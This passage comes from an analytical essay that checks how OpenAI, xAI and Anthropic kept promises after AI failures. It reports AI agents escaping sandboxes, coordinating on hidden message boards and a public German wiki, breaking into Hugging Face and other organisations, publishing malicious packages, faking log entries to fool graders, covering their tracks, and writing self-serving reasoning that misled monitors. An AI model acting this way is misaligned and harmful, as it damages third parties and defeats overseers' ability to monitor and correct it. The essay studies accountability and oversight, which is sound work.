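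The evidence on the tests is better. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (its report on the new model's safety testing) referred to the GPT-4o failure and reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, which addresses the cause it had identified in May. Within about three months, it had measured the problem on a major new model and published the result.

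OpenAI wrote and graded the test itself, though, and a good score doesn't show what would have happened after a bad one. A result from August 2025 also doesn't show that OpenAI applies the same test to its 2026 models, or to small updates between big launches, like the one that caused the April failure.

Lawsuits don't settle the matter either. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the best-known suit in August 2025, alleging that GPT-4o contributed to his suicide. He died two weeks before the April update, so a ruling against OpenAI would not show whether it kept the promises it made in May. It is also unclear what would count as a recurrence, because every chatbot flatters to some degree and OpenAI didn't say how much would be too much.

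### Grok's missing instructions

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation starts. The company said somebody had bypassed its review process and told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic.

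xAI had used this explanation before. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalled that in February the company had also blamed an unauthorised change, after Grok briefly censored some sources. And heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI still hadn't said how an unauthorised person could get that much access, or why nobody noticed at first.

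According to IT-Online, xAI made three promises:

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review "every prompt change".
2. It would add checks so that employees couldn't alter the prompt without review.
3. It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

These promises are better than most of OpenAI's. The first is unusually easy to check, and the second would count as a strong action in the ranking hospitals use if xAI enforced it in software.

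At about 11 p.m. on July 7, within eight weeks of making these promises, xAI updated some of the code that Grok relied on. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had accidentally restored a set of retired instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, which made it echo extremists.

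Willison found that the "politically correct" line had never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. Before xAI explained itself, he had used those prompts to guess at the cause and had picked a different line, which encouraged well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims. If xAI's account is right, a careful reader relying on the published prompts blamed the wrong text. Readers who had been told they could review every change would reasonably have assumed that they were seeing all the instructions Grok received, though xAI might reply that it had promised to publish its prompts, not every obsolete instruction left in its code.

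The monitoring team, if it existed by then, didn't prevent a long delay. The faulty update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8, and xAI said it had noticed the bad responses that morning. xAI therefore took at least three hours to switch Grok off after noticing the problem. Outsiders can't tell whether the team was slow to see the posts or had no authority to act on them.

It is harder to say whether xAI broke its promise about unreviewed changes. The July instructions came with an ordinary software update, and the passages Engadget quotes from xAI's explanation don't show whether anyone had reviewed the update. On a narrow reading, this was a new failure, since no rogue employee was involved.

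The July failure can be read more broadly as a recurrence, because in both cases new instructions reached the public chatbot before any test caught their effects. Extra checks on employees who edit the prompt would address only one way this can happen.

The instructions may not have been the whole cause. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a few lines in a prompt could make other companies' models behave the same way. If he is right, the underlying weakness was in how xAI had trained Grok, which none of the May promises covered.

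xAI did keep publishing for a while. In mid-July it changed Grok's instructions to stop the chatbot from searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and Willison could link to the exact edits. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was regularly releasing its full prompts, while six of the eight developers it looked at released none for their leading models.

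In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had changed several other projects that month but had not updated the Grok prompts since November 18, 2025. An outside collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, lists a prompt for a newer model, Grok 4.2. xAI therefore kept its most easily checked promise for about six months, with a serious gap in July, and then stopped.

### The image crisis of January 2026

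In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Researchers estimated as many as 6,700 such requests an hour, according to Lawfare. The French nonprofit AI Forensics analysed 20,000 of Grok's images from the week to January 1 and found that about half showed people in minimal clothing. Fortune (2026) reported that 2% of the sample appeared to show someone aged 18 or younger.

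xAI had explained its May and July failures within days. This time it was silent at first, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported. An "apology" did circulate, but Grok had generated it at a user's request, so it committed the company to nothing. When X's safety team responded on January 3, it blamed the users who had asked for the images and announced no fix, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Fortune's request for comment got the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies".

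Legal risk may partly explain the difference. Sexual images of children are illegal in many countries, so a frank account of how Grok came to produce them could have exposed xAI to far more liability than its account of a faulty prompt.

The public prompts were useful here, even though they were out of date by then. *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reported that xAI's published safety rules banned sexual material involving children but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women. Reporters could find this without a leak because of the May promise, which is a modest point in its favour.

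On January 14, xAI said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). The claim was specific enough for outsiders to test. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that by January 13–14 the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%. But xAI had already restricted image generation the week before, which may explain much of the fall.

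The promise was also narrow, covering only the Grok account on X. AI Forensics found that people could still make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app. A company can keep a promise like this while the same abuse continues on its other services. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, welcomed the new measures but kept its investigation open, partly to find out what had gone wrong.

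The main problem in January seems to have been a feature that xAI released with permissive rules. This was not the weakness that xAI had promised to fix in May, and nobody has shown that an unauthorised edit was involved. Round-the-clock monitoring wouldn't have helped much, since newspapers were describing the images for days before xAI acted. It is fairer to count this as a new failure at a company with a poor record than as a broken promise.

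### Two postmortems on Claude's answers

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude began complaining that its answers had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of secretly cutting quality to save money. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on September 17, confirmed that the answers had got worse but blamed three unrelated bugs:

- **Misrouted requests.** From August 5, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on August 29 made it much worse, and at the peak two days later it affected 16%. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go astray.
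- **Corrupted text.** From August 25, a misconfigured server sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- **Lost words.** A model writes by choosing repeatedly among the likeliest next words. A shortcut for finding those words sometimes dropped the likeliest one. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug since December 2024, until Anthropic removed it in the belief that it had fixed the cause.

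Anthropic's tests had missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where problems had occurred. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* noted that the company found the bugs only after many user reports.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, quality tests that would run continuously on the systems serving real customers, and better tools for tracing users' complaints to a cause. Only the second promise has a clear point of completion, and outsiders can't check any of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a technical objection from the programmer Mike Hearn. He saw no sign of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and thought Anthropic was relying more heavily on the broad kind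 of test that had just failed.

Six months later, users complained again. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions in early April 2026, according to *Mystery solved* (2026). On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code would think by default, because some users had found it too slow. It reversed this on April 7.
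- On March 26, it tried to save time by clearing old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug cleared it again at every later step, so Claude kept losing track of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it told Claude to keep its messages short. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

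These were new bugs, but users again noticed a decline that Anthropic's tests didn't initially reproduce, and Anthropic again took weeks to find the causes. It found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests after the complaints, although more sensitive testing was the first thing it had promised in September.

Anthropic may still have kept the promise about continuous tests. All three 2026 faults were in Claude Code and related products, and Anthropic said it could confirm immediately that the underlying model service was unaffected. The monitoring it had promised could well have helped it do so. If so, Anthropic kept its promise, but the promise didn't cover the part of the product that failed next, as in the invented case of the dosage tests that left out children. But this is a guess, because the April post doesn't mention the September post or what became of the commitments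 in it.

Anthropic did not clearly get faster at fixing faults either. In 2025 it took 30 days to correct the routing error and eight to withdraw the change that corrupted text. In 2026 it took 34 days to restore the longer thinking time, 15 to fix the memory bug and four to remove the instruction about length. The faults are too few and too different for the comparison to show much either way.

In the April post, Anthropic also repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is hard to reconcile with the March 4 change, which the company made to gain speed, knowing that its own tests showed "slightly lower intelligence." Anthropic had told users about the change inside the product and let them reverse it, but a customer who noticed worse answers and suspected a deliberate decision was partly right.

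Anthropic's new promises were more precise. The company said it would run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public. The last promise addresses a specific cause, because an experiment running only inside the company had made the memory bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic also reset every subscriber's usage limits, which, like Uber's coupons, compensated users rather than fixing the problem.

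### The commitments side by side

The table covers the main commitments. "Not established" means that the public evidence described here is too thin for a verdict.

| Commitment | Specific? | Could outsiders check? | Evidence it was done | Did the failure recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, May 2025:** test for sycophancy before launch | Mostly | Only through published scores | Yes for GPT-5, by OpenAI's account | Not established |
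| Block launches over behaviour | Partly, no threshold | No | Not established | Not established |
| Announce updates with known limitations | Yes | Yes | Not established | Not established |
| **xAI, May 2025:** publish every prompt change | Yes | Mostly, but not whether anything was missing | For six months, with a gap | Yes, July 2025 |
| Prevent unreviewed prompt edits | Yes | No | xAI's word only | Unclear, old instructions returned by another route |
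| Monitor Grok around the clock | Yes | Only through response times | xAI's word only | Yes, a 16-hour failure in July 2025 |
| **xAI, January 2026:** block revealing edits of real people on X | Yes | Yes | Partly, from outside measurements | Abuse continued on Grok's site and app |
| **Anthropic, September 2025:** more sensitive tests | No | No | Anthropic's word only | Yes, March–April 2026 |
| Continuous tests on live systems | Yes | No | Not established | Yes, but perhaps outside those systems |
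| **Anthropic, April 2026:** test every Claude Code prompt change | Yes | No | Not established | Not established |

If the signalling argument is right, companies committed to change will make promises that outsiders can check. xAI doesn't fit this well, because it made the most checkable promise of the three companies and then stopped keeping it. Anyone can see the date of xAI's last update, but no customer or regulator had made anything depend on the updates, so xAI lost very little by being caught. A checkable promise is a strong signal only if somebody is likely to check it and can act on what they find.

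Anthropic, by contrast, had a strong commercial reason to keep its promises, because its paying customers notice poor answers and can switch to a competitor, but only Anthropic could verify that it had kept them. Chemical companies kept the part of Responsible Care that saved them money, and by the same logic Anthropic probably did invest in better tests. The problem came back anyway, so recurrence is weak evidence that a promise was insincere.

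Repeat failures are also easier to notice at some companies than at others. A programmer can notice when Claude Code loses track of a task, and anyone on X could read what Grok had posted. Flattery is harder to notice, because the people who tried OpenAI's sycophantic model before its launch liked it. A year without complaints would therefore be reasonably good evidence that Anthropic's fixes had worked, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI's had.

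## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion: three accounts of one event

Users could see the chatbot failures for themselves, but OpenAI's agents went wrong inside a private test, and the public heard about it because another company caught them. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. Some escaped through a shared service for installing software. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

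Hugging Face and OpenAI each published an account of the intrusion, as did a small team from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of AI. Readers can therefore check the accounts against each other, which they could rarely do with the chatbot postmortems.

### The first accounts, in July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In late July it added a technical timeline of 17,613 separate actions, which the blogger Dubach summarises in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging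 Face later corrected its account of the attack's length to about four and a half days in all, with two and a half inside its own systems.

OpenAI (2026) came forward on July 21, a day after its staff connected their agents to the break-in. That was quick, though silence probably wouldn't have worked for long, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI wrote that its models had escaped a "highly isolated environment" to get hold of test solutions, and that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". It did not mention that the agents had worked together, or that there had been any earlier warning. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

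OpenAI had labelled these findings preliminary, and its investigation was two days old. In a July 28 update, it said the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

### Warning signs from May

OpenAI first described the earlier trouble in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 6. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26:

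- **May 12.** An agent that was missing a file left a note for other agents in the shared software service. The service gradually became a message board.
- **May 26.** Agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access.
- **June 27.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test run could continue.
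- **July 5.** After the service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about, and let the cybersecurity tests resume on July 7.
- **July 8.** Six minutes after midnight, Greenwich time, agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI did not realise that anything was wrong again until July 19, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. On July 17 it had contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. The alert on July 19 concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and staff discovered the link to Hugging Face the next day, when they found its credentials among the agents' files. The July post's claim that OpenAI's security team had discovered anomalous activity internally was therefore true, but readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught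 the break-in itself.

In the August report, OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know about the message board in early July, although its own responders had identified it on June 27. The information seems to have stopped somewhere between the on-call staff and their managers, and OpenAI said it was still reviewing how that happened. The company also seems to have been undecided about how much blame to accept. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post from the same day, says they "should have".

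OpenAI published much more than it needed to explain the escape. Nobody outside the company could have reconstructed the June 27 decision from Hugging Face's evidence, and disclosing it reflected badly on OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and called the decision to keep testing reckless. TNW's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* traces that charge to OpenAI's own account. But OpenAI employees were also talking to reporters that summer, so the company may have expected the story to come out anyway.

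### How many agents, and what they wanted

The third account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

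METR also disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents did it. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Many of the tasks (30–40%, the benchmark's creators estimate) are impossible because the flaw can't be exploited. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

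Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the programs at all. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and believed that the grader would also inspect a record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. They therefore wanted to know how the grader worked and how to fool it. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the grader "rather than stealing answer keys". (OpenAI's version of the test didn't inspect the record, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed.)

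The first explanation had spread by August 4, when the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote in a multistate letter to OpenAI that the intrusion was meant to "steal an answer key". OpenAI's own documents of August 26 differ slightly. The technical report still says the agents were looking for solutions online. The blog post agrees but adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for the sake of the grader, days after they had found the right flag.

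The difference matters for the remedy. If the agents were only trying to get answers, OpenAI could fix much of the problem by removing impossible tasks and storing the answers more securely. An agent that tries to deceive whoever checks its work is harder to fix, because developers rely on records of what agents do to supervise them. According to both accounts, the agents were trying to fool the automated grader, not people, which is somewhat reassuring.

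METR's and OpenAI's accounts seem to conflict on whether the tampering worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found faked entries, where an agent appeared to run one command but had really run another. All the cases it noticed were small trials. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received. OpenAI didn't show the investigators its report before publication, so they had no chance to ask about this first.

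### The terms of the independent investigation

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice to clear up questions about the data and fill gaps they had pointed out.

Over these extra visits, the investigators' collection grew from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion, to about 1,300. Most of these came from a search for every ExploitGym agent that had used the main board. To check whether the collection was complete, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

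The restrictions were considerable, though:

- **Dates.** OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which left out the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post about such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.
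- **Publication.** The investigators were free to describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and cut some details about how it had trained the main model. The investigators said that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.
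- **The main model.** The investigators couldn't put questions to the model that had driven the attack. OpenAI said it had locked the model away from its own researchers too.

The material was also far too much for three people to read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis, and said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. METR took no payment but accepted around $400,000 worth of free use of the model.

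In a footnote, the investigators acknowledged that their conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stood by their substantive claims. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts. Few investigators would admit this, and the admission makes the report more trustworthy in one way, but readers still can't tell which passages would have been harsher.

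Critics thought the terms had ruined the investigation. Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune (*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026) that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal objected that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access. He wanted dozens of people with no such relationship to have as much time as they needed. The investigators called the arrangement "an excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly in the middle of a crisis.

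Wildeford's comparison is too strong for the attack itself, since the investigators recovered most of the messages and the reasoning behind them. They also contradicted OpenAI's first account of the motive, which a captured investigation would be unlikely to do. Krueger's objection is harder to answer, because it is largely conceded in the footnote. The investigation's terms also limited the precedent it could set. The investigators explained the agents' conduct in detail but had no mandate to judge OpenAI's conduct, including why staff let the tests continue in June and whether the new safeguards would work. The public still has only OpenAI's word on those questions, which matter most for accountability.

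### The German website

On September 4, nine days after OpenAI's report, Reuters revealed another incident. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that agents had taken over DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Starting in May, they used it to share test answers, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and advice on hiding their activity. When a moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents made backups. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) put the total at 18,000 messages from agents using 3,700 names.

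Volunteer researchers had found all this in late August by searching the web for stray agents. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The officials may have known for longer, because the researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story, and didn't say when it learned of it.

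The technical report has a section on relevant activity in May and June, before the intrusion. The wiki appears in neither that section nor the blog post. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki episode had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so wouldn't have belonged in a report about the intrusion.

That would be a reasonable rule, but OpenAI didn't follow it consistently and included some unconnected incidents. The same section describes agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials on May 26 in what OpenAI calls an unrelated workload. A later section covers the attack on OpenAI's own systems, partly "to provide a more complete account", though OpenAI says that attack played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

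It could fairly reply that it had disclosed the general behaviour. The blog post says that agents in training sometimes left notes for each other in "some external system", and gives the hypothetical example of messages hidden in web addresses. But even a careful reader wouldn't have learned that agents had done this thousands of times on a stranger's public website, or that the owner had been trying to clean up after them.

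The independent investigation couldn't fill the gap, because the wiki activity began before its start date and wider patterns were out of scope. METR mentioned in a footnote that several researchers had described a general habit of building improvised message boards since at least May. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI directly about other cases. Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that in its August 31 reply, the company acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, without describing or counting them.

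More sites soon turned up, again found by volunteers. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents had left notes on a chemistry teacher's wiki and had used other people's access keys to query an FBI site for public crime statistics. Rabiega wrote in *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* that OpenAI had sent the European Commission a report on the German wiki, but that the Commission wouldn't say when it had arrived.

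This fits Dye's argument about silence fairly well. OpenAI wrote at length about the incident the victim had already announced, but said nothing publicly about the German wiki until someone found it.

### What OpenAI promised

The table applies the four questions to OpenAI's main commitments.

| Commitment | Specific? | Could outsiders check? | Evidence it was done | Did the failure recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
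| **July 2026:** publish a technical report | Yes, within "weeks" | Yes | Yes, August 26 | Does not apply |
| **August 2026:** cut high-risk tests off from the internet | Mostly | Only if escaped agents leave traces | OpenAI's word only | Not established |
| Monitor the reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or tests | Yes | No | OpenAI's word only | Not established |
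| Pause activity if staff can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes | Yes | No | OpenAI's word only | Not established |
| Build automatic shutdown | Partly, no date | No | Still in development when announced | Not established |
| Hold back its largest training run until it has more evidence of safety | Partly, no threshold | No | OpenAI's word only | Not established |
| **September 2026:** publish a framework for disclosing misalignment | Partly, within "weeks" | Yes | Not established | Not established |

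Several of these measures are stronger than anything in the chatbot postmortems. Cutting high-risk tests off from the internet counts as a strong action in the hospitals' ranking. The 30-minute rule addresses a cause that OpenAI had established. In June an alert went off and staff correctly worked out what the agents were doing, but the test continued. Under the new rule, an alert that serious should have stopped it. The rule still relies on people to act, which is presumably why OpenAI also wants automatic shutdown. TNW's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated that goal in its reply to Congress but declined to hand over the logs of the attack.

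It is harder to tell how much of this existed when OpenAI published the plan. The "Changes made" sections of the technical report mix finished work with tools that OpenAI "is developing" and tests that "will" look for weaknesses. OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the investigators had no mandate to test it.

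The early July repairs are a reason for caution. OpenAI removed the shared credentials and blocked the routes its agents had used, but the agents found another way out within about a day of OpenAI restarting the tests. The German wiki doesn't count as a recurrence, since it came before the August promises. But it suggests how outsiders might detect one, because agents that reach the open web tend to leave messages there.

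The monitoring plan also depends on models continuing to reveal their intentions in the reasoning they write out as they work. On September 3, eight days after publishing the plan, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own tests had found a substantial decline in how much the model's reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour, so the company could run its monitors on every test, as it promised, and still catch less. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked why OpenAI had released such a model so soon. He noted that safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for the investigation, had warned that the technical changes could make the next investigation harder.

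## Anthropic's account of its models' intrusions and how it was revised

OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face, on July 21, 2026, prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found three cases where Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described all three.

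According to Anthropic, the organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions. Based on Dye's argument about silence, we would expect a company to keep quiet about such cases, so the disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour. But Anthropic had to warn the organisations anyway, and readers of OpenAI's post were bound to wonder about other developers. Most of the facts in the July post have held up, but on September 9 Anthropic withdrew its explanation of them.

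### The July explanation

In each case Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic thought the models had "arguably reasonably" assumed that the real internet was part of the simulation.

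The three models behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on, in some runs reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5**, which Anthropic offers only to invited partners, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It continued to describe its surroundings as simulated.
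- **An internal research model** broke into one company's systems, then realised that the company was real and stopped.

The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it wanted more tests before saying so with confidence.

A careful reader could have doubted the diagnosis on the day it appeared, because Anthropic quoted Mythos 5 as reasoning, early in its run, that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", before it persuaded itself that the internet was fake. Anthropic also conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to "fall short of ideal behavior". By August 31, Anthropic was blaming two alignment problems as well as poor security (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

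### A fourth case and a wider search

On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January, while the earliest case in the July post was from April. The AI agent that Anthropic used for the July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, which was preparing to investigate the incidents.

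Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That search was far better than the first, but it still relied on Claude's judgment, and Claude can be misled by a transcript like Mythos 5's. When Anthropic ran one of its regular monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, compared with about 50% after researchers removed the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 had kept writing that everything was simulated, which misled the monitor. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July, and the company admitted that it had drawn strong conclusions about Claude's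 beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

### Replaying the runs with altered evidence

To find out whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the internet was fake, researchers cut off the transcript at a chosen point, changed what the model had just seen, and let it continue from there many times. Another Claude model simulated the responses to its commands, so no real systems were at risk. If the July explanation was right, signs that the internet was real should have made Mythos 5 stop.

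When the model was about to commit to its plan, realistic evidence raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but rarely did so when that would have meant abandoning its approach.

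Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It didn't establish that Mythos 5 knew its statements were false. Tools for reading the model's internal activity showed only weak signs of hidden doubts.

The July explanation was partly right. When researchers added a line explicitly saying that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Anthropic also still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed.

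Anthropic's tentative evidence of progress in July, which came from the research model, held up less well and may have been luck. When researchers replayed the model's run from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, though it might have stopped later.

These experiments have weaknesses. Most replays began with the attack already under way, which may have encouraged the models to continue, and AI graders classified most of the results. The comparisons between altered and unaltered replays are more reliable than any single percentage.

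### A choice between two versions of Mythos 5

The September report also described how Anthropic chose between two versions of Mythos 5. The training for one included exercises meant to teach it appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only if it accepted failure. The training for the other left these exercises out, partly because staff suspected that they made the model lazy, and also discouraged unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic chose it because employees found it much more usable.

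Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. A version it later trained with more of the exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 (lower is better).

The decision resembles OpenAI's launch of the flattering ChatGPT update, where managers also preferred the model that people enjoyed using. Outsiders could not have discovered Anthropic's decision, and disclosing it moves some of the blame from a testing firm's network settings to Anthropic's own choice of product. A company concerned only with its image would leave that out.

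### The British government's report

On August 4, five days after Anthropic's first post, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models, disclosed an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* covered 122 runs of one security challenge. In ten of them, AI agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press a software developer to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

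AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so this incident did not result from a connection left open by accident. It faulted itself for having no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, for some prompts that made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, and for being slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI also scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

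AISI was more cautious than Anthropic about what the model had believed. It wrote that the evidence so far was mixed and that it couldn't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI also had a reputation to protect, and blaming the model would have distracted from its own errors. But it wasn't selling Mythos 5, and it published within a week of the alert without settling on a diagnosis.

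In September Anthropic reassured readers that Claude had never tried to conceal its actions in the four incidents from Anthropic's own tests, and said it would assess the British case separately. AISI had already reported that Mythos 5 had covered its tracks, so someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had a more favorable impression of the model.

### The two reports of October 23

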